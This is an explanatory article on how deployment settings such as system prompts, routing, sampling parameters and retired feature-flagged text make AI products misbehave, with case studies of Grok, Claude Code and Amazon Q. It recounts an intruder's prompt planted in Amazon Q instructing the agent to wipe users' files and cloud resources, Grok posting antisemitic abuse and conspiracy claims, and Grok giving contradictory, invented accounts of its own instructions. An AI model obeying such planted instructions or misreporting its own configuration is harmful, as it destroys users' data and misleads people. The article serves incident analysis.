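# Deployment misconfiguration as a cause of AI system misbehavior

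## What is configured around an AI model, and what counts as misconfiguration

An AI product such as a chatbot or a coding assistant consists of a trained model and the software and settings through which people use it. The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that are produced by training and stay fixed while the product is in use. The product's configuration is everything set around the weights that affects its behavior, including the operator's instructions to the model, the parameters for generating text, the rules for routing requests between versions, the permissions that limit the model's actions, and the settings that control a release. An operator can change most of these in minutes without retraining, and a mistake in them can alter the product's behavior as sharply as a flaw in training. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok repeatedly posted about "white genocide" in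 South Africa, and its developer, xAI, blamed an "unauthorized modification" by an employee (Newsday, 2025).

### The path of a request

Before a chatbot answers a question, software called a router picks a model version, and a load balancer picks a machine to run it on. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a router that chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the need for tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". Smaller versions took over once a user reached a usage limit. One product name can therefore cover several sets of weights. If the rule that matches requests to models and machines is misconfigured, a request may reach a weaker model than the operator intended, or the right model on a server set up for other work.

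The request then passes to the harness, the software that assembles the model's input, runs its tools and manages its history. A language model retains nothing between calls, so the harness must supply the whole context every time. *The Codex CLI Agent Loop Explained* (2026) describes the fixed order in which *Codex*, OpenAI's coding agent, does this: a system message controlled from OpenAI's servers, definitions of the available tools, instructions gathered on the user's side from several sources, and finally the conversation so far, including the results of earlier tool calls. In most products, the operator's instructions, called the system prompt, come before the user's text, and the user usually never sees them.

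Any part of this assembly can be wrong. The system prompt may contain a false statement or a line left over from an older version, a tool definition may be missing, or the rule for trimming a long history may cut too much. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026), a catalogue of faults in agent software, includes incorrect model names, misconfigured endpoints (the addresses at which a harness reaches a model) and truncated prompts among those at the boundary between harness and model. Truncation is especially hard to notice. Vinay (2025) points out in *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* that the model never receives the missing text, so nothing signals a failure, and the user sees only an abrupt change of personality or goal.

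Before the model can process the assembled conversation, software has to convert it into tokens, each a word or part of a word. A chat template sets the exact format that model requires, including special markers, called control tokens, for where each turn begins and ends. A template that was made for a different model or is missing a marker produces input unlike anything the model was trained on. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing*, sorted 705 failures reported by users of the open models DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen, and traced 37 to software that mishandled control tokens.

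The server now generates the answer. For each position, the model computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary. The server turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token, and the process repeats with that token added to the input. The conversion to probabilities depends on temperature, a parameter that controls how random the choice is. If *z*ᵢ is the score of token *i* and *T* is the temperature, the token's probability is exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) divided by the sum of exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*) over all tokens *j*. A low *T* concentrates the choice on the few most likely tokens, and a high *T* spreads it out. A second parameter, top-p, keeps only the most likely tokens whose probabilities together reach a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999. Operators also set a maximum length and, for models that reason before answering, a reasoning effort, which controls how much they reason. A wrong value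 for any of these settings changes the output without changing the model's weights.

Many products check a model's answer before showing it to the user. The filter is often a smaller model that scores the answer for forbidden content and blocks anything above a threshold. If the threshold is too high, harmful text gets through, and if it is too low, the filter blocks ordinary answers. An operator may also leave the filter off, or apply it to only some of the ways users can reach the model.

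Unlike a chatbot's output, an agent's output may be an instruction to run a command, edit a file or send a message. Permissions determine whether the harness carries it out. The list of permitted tools, the files and network addresses within reach, and the actions that need a person's approval can all be set wrongly. After an action, the harness adds the result to the model's input and calls the model again, a cycle that OpenAI calls the agent loop. A long task may repeat this loop many times, so a small error in how the harness handles history can recur at every step.

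### Three kinds of fault

In its computer security glossary, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *configuration settings* as parameters that people can change in hardware, software or firmware and that affect a system's security or function. It defines *misconfiguration* as an "incorrect or suboptimal" configuration that may lead to vulnerabilities. Because the definition includes "suboptimal" configurations, a setting can work exactly as an engineer specified and still be a misconfiguration.

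A deployment misconfiguration is a configuration that changes how an AI system behaves and that its operator either did not intend or chose in error. Because the concern is the system's behavior, this definition does not depend on security. The operator is the organization that runs the product, so a change that an employee deliberately makes against the organization's rules counts as unintended.

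Two episodes at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, illustrate the range. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes a clear case of an unintended setting. In late August 2025, a misconfiguration on servers running Google's TPU chips occasionally caused tokens that should rarely appear to be given high probability, so Claude put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Anthropic fixed the problem by restoring the old configuration.

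A badly chosen setting is harder to identify, because someone has to judge that the choice was an error. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, describes a possible example in the company's coding agent, Claude Code. On March 4 Anthropic lowered the agent's default reasoning effort from high to medium because long reasoning sometimes made the program appear frozen. In its tests, medium effort had produced slightly lower intelligence and much shorter delays on most tasks. The setting worked as designed, but users complained that the agent had become less capable, and on April 7 Anthropic reversed the change and called it the wrong tradeoff. An operator's reversal is good evidence of a bad choice but not proof, since a company may also give up a defensible setting to placate its customers.

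The same account also describes a software bug. On March 26 Anthropic released a change meant to clear old reasoning once from any session left idle for more than an hour. The code also cleared it on every later turn, so Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier decisions. Strictly, this was a bug rather than a misconfiguration, because the intended setting was reasonable and the program failed to carry it out. It belongs with the other cases because it has the same effect. The model's weights are unchanged but receive the wrong input, and the user cannot tell which kind of fault is responsible.

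Real incidents mix these kinds. In December 2024 Anthropic's engineers added a workaround for a fault that occasionally dropped the most probable token. In August 2025 they removed it, believing they had repaired the underlying cause, which exposed a deeper bug in the software that selects tokens. Whether this counts as a bad decision or a software bug depends on which step one treats as the cause. Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025) met the same difficulty in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, where they classified 156 severe incidents at Microsoft by the cause that appeared earliest in each incident's summary. That rule makes counting possible but hides combinations, so the following sections label each incident with every fault that contributed to it.

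Published counts depend heavily on where researchers draw these lines. Ranganathan and colleagues attributed 25 of their incidents, about 16%, to model configuration. Most of those involved missing or incorrect headers, the metadata sent with a request. They classified misconfigured deployment templates under infrastructure, and adding those, roughly eight more incidents by their percentages, brings the share to about a fifth. Yu and colleagues attributed about a quarter of their failures to users' configuration and usage, but they were studying people who run open models on their own machines. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) ties configuration problems to failed starts and runtime errors, a definition that excludes settings that change what a model writes without causing an error.

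### Why the faults are hard to see

Changes are the main source of failure in ordinary online services too. *Tenets of SRE* (Treynor Sloss, 2017) attributes roughly 70% of outages to changes in a live system, based on the experience of Google's site reliability engineers, who keep its services running. Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis* gives a similar total, based on a sample of thousands of postmortems (written accounts of incidents and their causes) from 2010 to 2017. Releases of new program code triggered 37% of outages, and configuration changes triggered 31%. A configuration change that triggers an outage may only expose a deeper cause, such as a bug that had been in the code for years. The figures come from one company and predate today's AI products, for which no comparable count exists.

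A misconfigured language model usually goes on answering in fluent prose, so its failure can be harder to notice than an outage. Google's *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering* describes a caching bug that took YouTube down worldwide for fifteen minutes in 2016, and anyone who tried to watch a video could see that something had broken. In *Ekka*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied such silent errors in vLLM and SGLang, two popular programs for running models. One fault in vLLM cut the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 model on a standard test by nearly 30% without triggering a warning. Asked to total a sandwich order, the model answered $29 on a reference program and $100 on the faulty one, and its working looked equally orderly in both. Developers spent months on wrong diagnoses before they found the cause, a misused attention mechanism deep in the code.

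Wrong settings, like that software bug, can cause failures without producing an error. In Yu and colleagues' data, incorrect configuration settings led to 72 crashes and to 63 cases in which the program kept running but produced bad output. Faults in the software that converts text to tokens led to bad output in 41 cases and crashes in 10. Monitoring built around error codes will miss such cases of bad output. Microsoft's systems detected about 74% of the 156 incidents automatically, before any customer complained, but all of those incidents had error codes, so the figure indicates little about how well the same systems would detect an answer that was merely worse.

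Misconfiguration is also hard to notice because a model can answer the same prompt differently on different runs. Vinay cites work in which repeated runs of multi-step reasoning tasks diverged by more than 20 to 30%. If a model passes a test 70% of the time and a bad setting lowers that by three percentage points, it takes well over 3,000 independent trials with each setting to distinguish the drop from chance at the usual statistical thresholds, more than any individual user runs. Anthropic's staff found the first complaints of March 2026 hard to separate from normal feedback, and neither their evaluations nor their own use of the product initially reproduced the problem. In 2025 the company's benchmarks had failed to detect the damage partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake.

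Faults are harder to diagnose when they overlap. In both of Anthropic's episodes, several faults began on different dates and affected different groups of users, so the complaints contradicted one another and looked like a general decline, which people tend to blame on the model. Vinay notes that engineering teams often take the unstable output produced by conflicting instructions as a sign of an unreliable model, although telling the two causes apart requires varying the configuration while holding the weights fixed.

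### Limits of the evidence

Most detailed accounts of these incidents come from the company responsible, which has an interest in how people understand them. A wrong setting is easier to admit than a flawed model or deliberate cost-cutting. Anthropic stated in both of its accounts that it does not deliberately degrade its models, but nobody outside the company can test that directly. Fortune (2026) reported user complaints and accusations of poor transparency nine days before the second account appeared, so the symptoms have independent support, but the explanation of the caching bug comes only from Anthropic. That explanation is somewhat more credible because both accounts include details that reflect poorly on the company, such as the bug having passed several human and automated code reviews.

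Outsiders can inspect some of the surrounding software. According to *OpenAI spills technical details about how its AI coding agent works*, OpenAI and Anthropic publish the code of their command-line coding tools but not that of ChatGPT or Claude's web interface. Routing is harder to observe. Fortune (2025) noted that when GPT-5 appeared, outsiders could not establish whether GPT-4 had also relied on a router. Microsoft's researchers published only totals because confidentiality agreements covered the raw incident records. Yu and colleagues released their data, but it consists of problems that users reported, and users are more likely to report a crash than a slightly worse answer.

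The public record can show how misconfigurations arise and what they do, but not how often they occur, because operators don't notice or publish every incident. The known cases lean toward widely used products whose customers complain in public, especially programmers, who can often tell when a tool's work has gotten worse. A wrong setting in a small company's customer-service bot could persist for months without being publicly reported.

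## System prompts that told the model the wrong thing

A system prompt is ordinary text, so an operator can often change it without writing code. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) lists its usual contents as the model's role, safety policies, answer format and limits on tool use. According to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?*, Microsoft instructed Sydney, a chatbot it released in 2023, to keep answers short and decline to make jokes that could hurt a group of people. Prompts also grow as operators patch problems they discover after release. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* cites Drew Breunig's review of Claude's 17,000-word system prompt, which contained many such patches. One patch was an instruction to recognize Donald Trump as president, added because the model's knowledge ended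 in October 2024.

### How one sentence reaches every conversation

The harness puts the system prompt at the start of every conversation. The model then draws its answer *a* from a probability distribution *p*(*a* | *s*, *u*), where *s* is the system prompt and *u* is what the user has written. Retraining changes *p*, while editing the prompt only replaces *s* with a new text *s*′, which can shift the answers to every possible *u* at once. In a product with millions of users, one added sentence goes into millions of calls to the model, most of them about subjects its writer never considered. Commenting on antisemitic posts that Grok made in July 2025, Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute said that a single sentence can fundamentally change how such systems respond (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*).

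When an operator edits a system prompt to change the answers on one subject, answers on other subjects should stay almost the same, but no part of the software enforces this. An ordinary program runs a special-case rule only after the computer checks that its condition is met. In a prompt, the condition ("if the user asks about farming") is just more text, and the model has to work out whether it applies. If the writer forgets the condition, or words the instruction as an order to address the subject, the model may bring the subject up even when users ask about something else. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, told 404 Media that models can react unpredictably to hidden instructions, especially ones that contradict other instructions from the operator or the user.

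### Two edits to Grok

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released its Grok 3 model in the third week of February 2025 and was soon patching its prompt. When users asked who in the United States deserved the death penalty, Grok named Trump first. The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) describes the quick fix, an added instruction that stopped Grok from commenting on such cases while engineers looked for the cause.

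That weekend users found another new line in Grok's system prompt. It told Grok to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation", and xAI's management had not approved it. Some users found it by turning on the "Think" setting, which displays the reasoning the model writes before its answer, and asking Grok to name the biggest spreader of misinformation. The reasoning mentioned an explicit instruction not to name either man. TechCrunch's *Grok 3 appears to have briefly censored unflattering mentions of Trump* (2025) reports that its staff reproduced the behavior once, and that Grok was naming Trump again by the morning of Sunday, February 23. A user called Wyatt Walls posted screenshots of the prompt, according to VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources*.

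Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder, confirmed the edit. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that he blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and had changed the prompt without asking anyone. He said that Musk was not involved and that xAI had reversed the edit as soon as users pointed it out. The Decoder's account is somewhat different: xAI's reviewers missed the change before a larger update went live. Both accounts may be true if reviewers approved the update without reading that line, but a company with no review needs a different fix from one whose reviewers overlook things. xAI did not say how long the line had been in use.

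Babuschkin also argued that the system had worked as it should because xAI's prompts were open to inspection. The Decoder pointed out that the prompt included an instruction never to display it. Babuschkin said this was meant to keep the text from appearing in answers by accident. xAI did not start publishing its prompts until May, so in February they were open only in the sense that a determined user could get Grok to print them.

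The May edit produced much stranger behavior. According to an xAI statement reprinted by VentureBeat, someone changed the prompt of the Grok reply bot on X, xAI's social network, without authorization at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14. The new text directed Grok to give "a specific response on a political topic". Grok then began to discuss claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa under posts that had nothing to do with the country. Users had asked about HBO's name changes and a wrestling match, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, and about Manchester United players and a person's selfies, according to PinkNews' *Elon Musk’s Grok AI chatbot loses it* (2025).

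The instruction interfered with some answers more than others. When asked for the baseball player Gunnar Henderson's statistics, Grok gave a figure and then began discussing attacks on white farmers. When asked whether a report of a pitcher's pay was accurate, it did not mention baseball. The edit evidently affected what Grok talked about more than what it concluded. Many replies called the genocide claim debated, which gave it more credibility than it deserves, but some of the same replies cited South African courts and official data that contradict it.

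Users noticed the behavior on Wednesday afternoon, hours after the time xAI gave for the edit. Aric Toler, a *New York Times* journalist, was among the first to draw attention to it. *Musk's Grok AI chatbot says it 'appears that I was instructed'* (2025), a CNBC report published by NBC DFW, describes how CNBC got the same behavior from several accounts. Within a few hours of the first complaints, the replies had stopped and someone had deleted many of the old ones. According to Platformer, xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day before it published its statement late on Thursday.

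By then two computer scientists had already pointed to the system prompt. Matthew Guzdial of the University of Alberta told 404 Media that a subtler change to the model's weights would have affected only relevant questions and would have taken much longer to make. Golden Gate Claude, which Anthropic released in 2024, weakens the first argument. Engineers had amplified the model's internal features representing the Golden Gate Bridge, and it brought up the bridge in answer to unrelated questions. Riedl suggested that Grok might have been altered in a similar way, or that a faulty round of fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) might have taught it to apply a new pattern too widely. Guzdial's argument about speed is stronger, although an operator can deploy or withdraw a retrained model as abruptly as a prompt. The symptoms fit an edited prompt best, which agrees with xAI's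 statement, so this part of the explanation does not rest on the company's word alone.

Outsiders have no such check on the claim that the edit was unauthorized. xAI did not publish the text that caused the replies or name the person who wrote it. It said that the person had circumvented its review process, but not how. xAI never directly blamed an employee in its statement, although its promise to stop employees from changing the prompt without review implies that one was responsible. heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt* noted that xAI also did not explain how the change had initially gone unnoticed. The company began publishing its prompts and promised stricter review and round-the-clock monitoring. heise found no political steering in the published versions, but xAI chose to release those after the incident, and they don't show what text was in use on May 14.

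Whether this was a misconfiguration depends on who was responsible for the edit, and that person has not been named. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Says ‘Unauthorized Modification’ Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* noted that on the day before the edit, Musk had shared a post describing rows of white crosses in South Africa as memorials to murdered white farmers, and that Grok had told users the crosses commemorated farmers of every race. Gizmodo suspected Musk was behind the edit but acknowledged that it had no proof, and it thought workers trying to please their boss could equally have been responsible. The public evidence fits two accounts. A junior employee may have broken the rules, in which case the configuration differed from what the operator intended, or someone with authority over the product may have ordered the change, in which case it was a deliberate policy that went wrong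 in execution.

The edit's full effect is also unclear. In the same week, Grok expressed doubt that the Nazis had murdered six million Jews, a figure historians have established beyond reasonable dispute. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reported that xAI had not said whether the same edit caused those replies.

### Grok's accounts of its own instructions

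During both incidents, people asked Grok what had happened, and news reports quoted its answers. In May those answers contradicted one another. On Wednesday Grok replied to CNBC that it appeared to have been instructed to address "white genocide" and that the instruction probably reflected Musk's influence. On Thursday morning it replied to CNBC that nobody had programmed it to promote such ideas. Mediaite's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Can’t Stop Talking About ‘White Genocide’* (2025) quotes a detailed technical explanation from Grok, which attributed the behavior to a fine-tuning update that had given the topic too much weight. That explanation conflicts with xAI's account of an edited prompt. After xAI published its statement, Grok attributed the incident to a "rogue employee".

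A language model can repeat text that is in its input, so it may be able to reproduce its current system prompt accurately. It has no such record of who wrote the prompt, when it changed or how engineers trained the weights, unless that information is in the input too. When someone asks it for a cause, it produces a plausible one. The reply bot's answers to CNBC on Wednesday referred to users' posts and news reports about its behavior, so its apparent confession may have been a summary of other people's suspicions. If xAI had removed the instruction by Thursday, the model no longer had it in its input when it issued its denial, and the denial was not evidence about the day before.

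The text of a prompt is better evidence than a model's account of it, but the text still needs confirmation from outside the model. In February, Babuschkin acknowledged the line that users had extracted. In May, Grok gave the social scientist Zeynep Tufekci what it presented as the altered passage of its prompt, but Platformer warned that chatbots invent such text, and xAI never published the real passage for comparison.

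### A length limit that passed its tests

A prompt edit at Anthropic did harm after weeks of testing. The company's Claude Opus 4.7 model tended to write at length, which made it better at hard problems but used more tokens. In the weeks before the model's release, engineers adjusted Claude Code to suit it. They addressed the wordiness through training, the system prompt, and changes to how the program displays the model's reasoning. One instruction they added to the prompt was to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and to keep final responses to 100 words "unless the task requires more detail".

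Anthropic tested the addition internally for multiple weeks and saw no drop in scores on the evaluations it had chosen. It released the new prompt with Opus 4.7 on April 16, 2026. The company was already investigating complaints about Claude Code, which it traced to the two earlier faults in reasoning effort and in the handling of old reasoning. As part of that investigation, engineers removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations on each version. On one evaluation, the length limit had lowered the scores of both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by 3%. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20.

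Anthropic did not explain why a limit meant to shorten the model's messages also made its code slightly worse, so any explanation is an inference. What an agent writes between tool calls stays in its history, so a note on why a test failed, or on which file still needs a change, can be useful ten steps later. An agent held to 25 words between tool calls may leave such notes out. The limit on final responses had an exception for tasks that needed more detail, but the limit on text between tool calls had none.

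Anthropic had added the instruction because of a habit of Opus 4.7, but Claude Code used the same prompt with Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic lists all three models as affected. Users of Opus 4.7 had little chance of noticing the instruction's effect, because it arrived on the same day as the model. They had never used the model in Claude Code without the limit, so any weakness would have looked like a trait of the new model.

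A 3% drop on one evaluation is weak evidence by itself. Anthropic did not name the test, give a margin of error or say whether it meant percentage points or a share of the score. Running more evaluations also produces more false alarms. If each of twenty independent tests has a 5% chance of showing a drop where none exists, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Chance is a less likely explanation because two models showed the same drop, and Anthropic considered the instruction's effect outsized. Anthropic also attributed the harm to the length limit in combination with other prompt changes, so the limit might have done less harm in a different prompt.

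The original tests could miss the problem even when run correctly. An evaluation measures the average quality of answers over a fixed set of tasks, so if an edit harms only some kinds of task and the set contains few of them, the average barely changes. Anthropic's engineers had checked the edit on the inputs they thought to include, and the harm appeared on others.

### A hostile prompt in Amazon's coding assistant

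In July 2025 Amazon distributed an intruder's prompt in its Amazon Q Developer extension, an AI coding assistant for the editor Visual Studio Code. In the prompt, the intruder told the agent to return the user's computer to nearly its factory state and to delete the user's files and cloud resources. The extension had been installed more than 964,000 times, according to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025).

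AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), a bulletin from Amazon's cloud division, attributes the intrusion to a configuration error in the system that built the extension. The source code was in a public GitHub repository, where anyone can propose a change. An automated build service held a credential for that repository with broader permissions than it should have had. According to a companion bulletin, AWS (2025), the service built proposed changes automatically, and an outsider could submit one that exposed the credential during the build. The intruder did this and used the credential to write the malicious code directly into the repository. Amazon's release process then included the code automatically. The intruder told reporters that the first step took place on July 13. Amazon published the compromised version, 1.84.0, on July 17.

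According to the bulletins, the stolen credential let the intruder add malicious code without Amazon's staff accepting a proposal. Last Week in AWS, a newsletter about Amazon's cloud business, assumed instead that staff had accepted the intruder's proposal without reading it. Careful review of outside proposals would not have been enough to stop the code, but a check of everything that had changed since the previous release could have found it.

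The text was in the extension's code, not in Q's own system prompt. The code was meant to pass it to Q's command-line agent as a task when the editor started. The difference is small for the user, since in both cases the operator's software gives the model an instruction that the user neither wrote nor saw.

Reports disagreed about whether the injected code ran. AWS stated that a syntax error had kept it from executing, while *Amazon AI coding agent hacked to inject data wiping commands* (Toulas, 2025) mentioned reports that it had executed without doing harm. NIST's *CVE-2025-8217 Detail* (2025), an entry in the US government's software vulnerability database, reconciles the two accounts by explaining that the code ran when the extension started, but the syntax error kept it from successfully calling the agent. The model never received the prompt, so the incident doesn't show whether Q would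 have followed it.

The database lists Amazon as the source of its entry, so the entry is not an independent finding. Last Week in AWS objected that Amazon could not know whether customers had lost data, because the prompt told the agent to record its deletions in a file on the customer's own machine. That objection became much weaker once AWS identified the syntax error, which kept the agent from receiving the task and so from deleting anything. Other people could also examine the code, which remained in existing installations of version 1.84.0. In messages to 404 Media, reported in *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*, the intruder claimed to have broken the code on purpose as a warning about Amazon's security. Nobody has confirmed that motive, and none of Amazon's safeguards is known to have stopped the prompt.

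Amazon was slow to tell its customers. Toulas reported that security researchers alerted the company on July 23 and that a clean version followed the next day. According to Last Week in AWS, Amazon withdrew the compromised version without notifying users. 404 Media broke the story on the morning of July 23, and AWS published a bulletin that evening that initially mentioned only an attempted modification. In a revised bulletin on July 25, AWS acknowledged that the malicious code had been distributed with the extension.

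### How visible each fault was

Readers did not need to know anything about South Africa or language models to tell that something was wrong with Grok's replies in May, because South Africa has no place in an answer about baseball. The replies were also public, so people who had not asked the question could see and share them. A private chatbot with the same fault would have confused each user separately.

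The February edit removed material from Grok's answers, which is harder to notice than an addition. An answer about misinformation that omits Musk and Trump can look ordinary, and users saw one only if they asked about that subject. The edit came to light through Grok's reasoning display. In April The Decoder found that Grok had again stopped naming Musk and Trump and now called the question inconclusive. This time nobody had extracted an instruction, and no engineer had confirmed a change. The Decoder inferred that the change was deliberate because Grok 2 and Grok 3 both gave the new answer however the question was phrased, but it could not establish whether xAI had edited a prompt, retrained the models or changed something else.

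No single answer could reveal the fault in Claude Code's length limit. Coding agents fail at some tasks under any prompt, so a user who watched one fail could not know that a different prompt would have worked. The drop in performance appeared only when engineers ran the same tasks with and without the limit. Amazon's planted prompt never reached the model, so it had no effect on the assistant's answers and could have been found only by reading the code. If it had worked, the first visible symptom might have been a customer's missing files.

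The May edit to Grok was badly made and easy to catch because it affected answers to questions that had nothing to do with South Africa. If it had affected only questions about the country, the people asking them would have received slanted answers, and most would have had no other version to compare. Platformer expected later attempts to be subtler and more relevant to the user's question, which would remove the off-topic answers that exposed this edit within a day.

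## Old instructions and dormant code brought back by an update

An operator can also damage a product with an instruction it has retired but not deleted. To stop using a block of prompt text, an engineer may turn off a feature flag (a switch that controls installed code) or send requests through a newer part of the program. The old text stays in the code. If a later change turns the flag back on or sends requests through the old part again, the harness puts the text back into the prompt, even though nobody has written or approved any new text.

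### How retired text stays within reach

Engineers tend to add switches, called feature flags, faster than they remove them. *Automating Feature Flag Cleanup at Scale with Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports more than 56,000 flags at DoorDash, the delivery company where Chandratre and Datar, who wrote the paper, work. In May 2026, 1,659 of these were stale, which at DoorDash means mainly that nobody had changed them for 90 days and the code still referred to them. Staff create about 2,300 flags a month, and removing one by hand takes an estimated one to two hours. *Feature Toggle Dynamics in Large-Scale Systems* (Tërnava, 2026) reports a similar imbalance in two large open-source programs. Developers of Kubernetes, which manages software across many servers, added 603 flags in about eight and a half years and removed 448. The median Kubernetes flag lasted 734 days, compared with 185 days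 at GitLab, a platform for software developers.

Prompts can also accumulate old text. Dingler (2026), in *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting*, uses the term "prompt debt" for the backlog of prompts that have no owner, tests or documentation, including phrases whose purpose nobody remembers. *PromptDebt* (2025), a study of shortcomings that developers admit to in their own code, found that the most common shortcomings specific to language models involved prompts. Dingler notes that such counts miss problems developers have not noticed. Deleting a sentence from a prompt never stops a program from building, so engineers get no quick confirmation that the deletion was safe. Disabling the text instead can therefore seem more cautious.

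Suppose the harness builds a system prompt from a fixed text and several optional blocks, each with its own on/off switch. To bring back an old block, a programmer only has to change the code that sets its switch. Review tools normally show the lines that a change adds or removes, with a few lines around them. The reviewer therefore sees the new rule for the switch but not the text of the block, which hasn't changed and may be in another file. At DoorDash, a flag's name, the function that reads it and the code that depends on it are in three different files.

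The change may not mention prompts. For example, a programmer might move a bot onto a shared function that still adds the old block for some other purpose. Reading every possible prompt in advance soon becomes impractical, since ten independent on/off switches allow 1,024 different prompts.

### Grok on July 7 and 8, 2025

On Monday, July 7, 2025, at about 11 p.m. Pacific time, xAI updated code that ran before the Grok reply bot on X. In a statement published that Friday night, xAI (2025) wrote that the update had unexpectedly added "deprecated instructions" to the bot's input, meaning instructions that had been retired but not necessarily removed. One of the eleven instructions described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", and others told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to reply "just like a human". After the "white genocide" replies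 in May, xAI had promised to review changes to Grok's prompt, but this update changed code. The company did not publish the code or explain why the old text was still there.

By Tuesday Grok was posting antisemitic abuse. Czopek traces one series of replies to a troll account named Cindy Steinberg, which had called children killed in a Texas flood "future fascists". Grok responded to the surname with "every damn time", a catchphrase from an antisemitic meme. When a user asked which 20th-century figure could best deal with "this problem", Grok named Adolf Hitler, and when asked why, it described rounding people up and putting them in camps. It also called itself "MechaHitler", after a video game character. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* reports that neo-Nazi accounts goaded it into recommending a second Holocaust, and that other users got it to write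 violent rape narratives. Turkey blocked some access to Grok, and Poland planned to report xAI to the European Commission.

xAI noticed the posts on Tuesday morning and disabled the bot at about 3:13 p.m. Pacific time, a little over 16 hours after the update. It then looked for the responsible lines through ablations, the kind of piece-by-piece removal that Anthropic later used on Claude Code's prompt. xAI identified three: the line about offending people, the one about tone, and the one about replying like a human, which also told Grok to keep the post engaging.

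The line about tone could explain the abuse. The bot's input includes earlier posts in the thread, so an instruction to match their tone produces hateful answers in a hateful thread. Tests on ordinary posts could easily miss this. xAI said it normally tests the bot together with its prompt and tools before a release, but did not say whether this update had skipped those tests or passed them. After deleting the old instructions, its engineers simulated the posts and threads that had set off the abuse to confirm that it had stopped. They gave no figures for these tests or for the ablations.

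### Evidence for other causes

xAI had also changed Grok's prompt on purpose that weekend. According to The Verge's *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’*, it added new lines to the published version at 7:01 p.m. Eastern time on Sunday, about 31 hours before the update it later blamed. One told Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased". Another told it not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. On Tuesday morning, before the shutdown, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*, reported that Lucas Hansen of CivAI, a nonprofit that explains AI to the public, attributed a shift in Grok's politics to the new lines.

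The timing favors xAI's explanation for the worst posts. If the weekend's lines had been enough to make Grok praise Hitler, the praise should have begun by Monday, but the examples that Czopek dates are from Tuesday. The update cannot account for a reply, also described by The Verge, in which Grok repeated an antisemitic stereotype about Jewish executives in Hollywood, because that reply appeared before xAI had published even the Sunday lines. *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* (Willison, 2025) notes that xAI updated its public collection of prompts by hand, so the lines may have been in use before they were public.

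Later tests showed that the published lines affected Grok's politics. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes how reporters asked Grok 41 political questions under prompts xAI had used at different times. When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to answer under the May 16 prompt and named the left under the July 6 prompt. This was a partisan slant, but much less extreme than recommending camps. NPR reported that xAI removed the "politically incorrect" line on Tuesday, which suggests that the company suspected it at the time, but the statement does not list it among the causes. According to The Decoder, xAI again allowed such answers from July 15, so by then it had either decided the line was not to blame or wanted it enough to accept some risk.

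xAI's ablations don't settle the matter, because two lines can do harm together that neither does alone. If the abuse needed both an old line and a new one, deleting either would have stopped it, and engineers who deleted the old one could have concluded that it was the cause. To rule this out, they would have had to test the old block with and without the weekend's lines. xAI has not said whether they did.

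The public record only partly confirms that the returning text was old. In May, The Verge's *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* quoted instructions from the reply bot's prompt that described Grok as "extremely skeptical" and told it not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media". The block that returned in July contains the same words, so at least part of it had been in use before. xAI considered the line about offending people one of the main causes, but Willison could not find that line in the history of xAI's published prompts. It may date from before xAI began publishing them, or the published prompts may have been incomplete.

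Two news reports also cast doubt on xAI's claim that Grok was reflecting extremist posts. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) noted that some of the Nazi references came without prompting from users. CBS News found that when users pointed out that Grok had misidentified "Cindy Steinberg", it acknowledged the mistake but kept making antisemitic comments, sometimes in the same conversation. An instruction to match the tone of a thread does not easily explain why the abuse continued after corrections, although the instruction to be engaging and unafraid of offense might.

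Musk's explanations shifted. On July 9 he wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please and be manipulated". That fits a tone-matching instruction, but he partly blamed users and did not mention old code. In a post that Saturday, quoted by News From The States, he wrote that his team had spent hours "trying to solve this with the system prompt", but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", meaning in the trained model. If "this" was the antisemitic output, the remark is hard to reconcile with xAI's statement that the cause was independent of the model. In August, according to Jewish Insider, xAI's head of legal affairs told lawmakers that the episode was "a bug, plain and simple".

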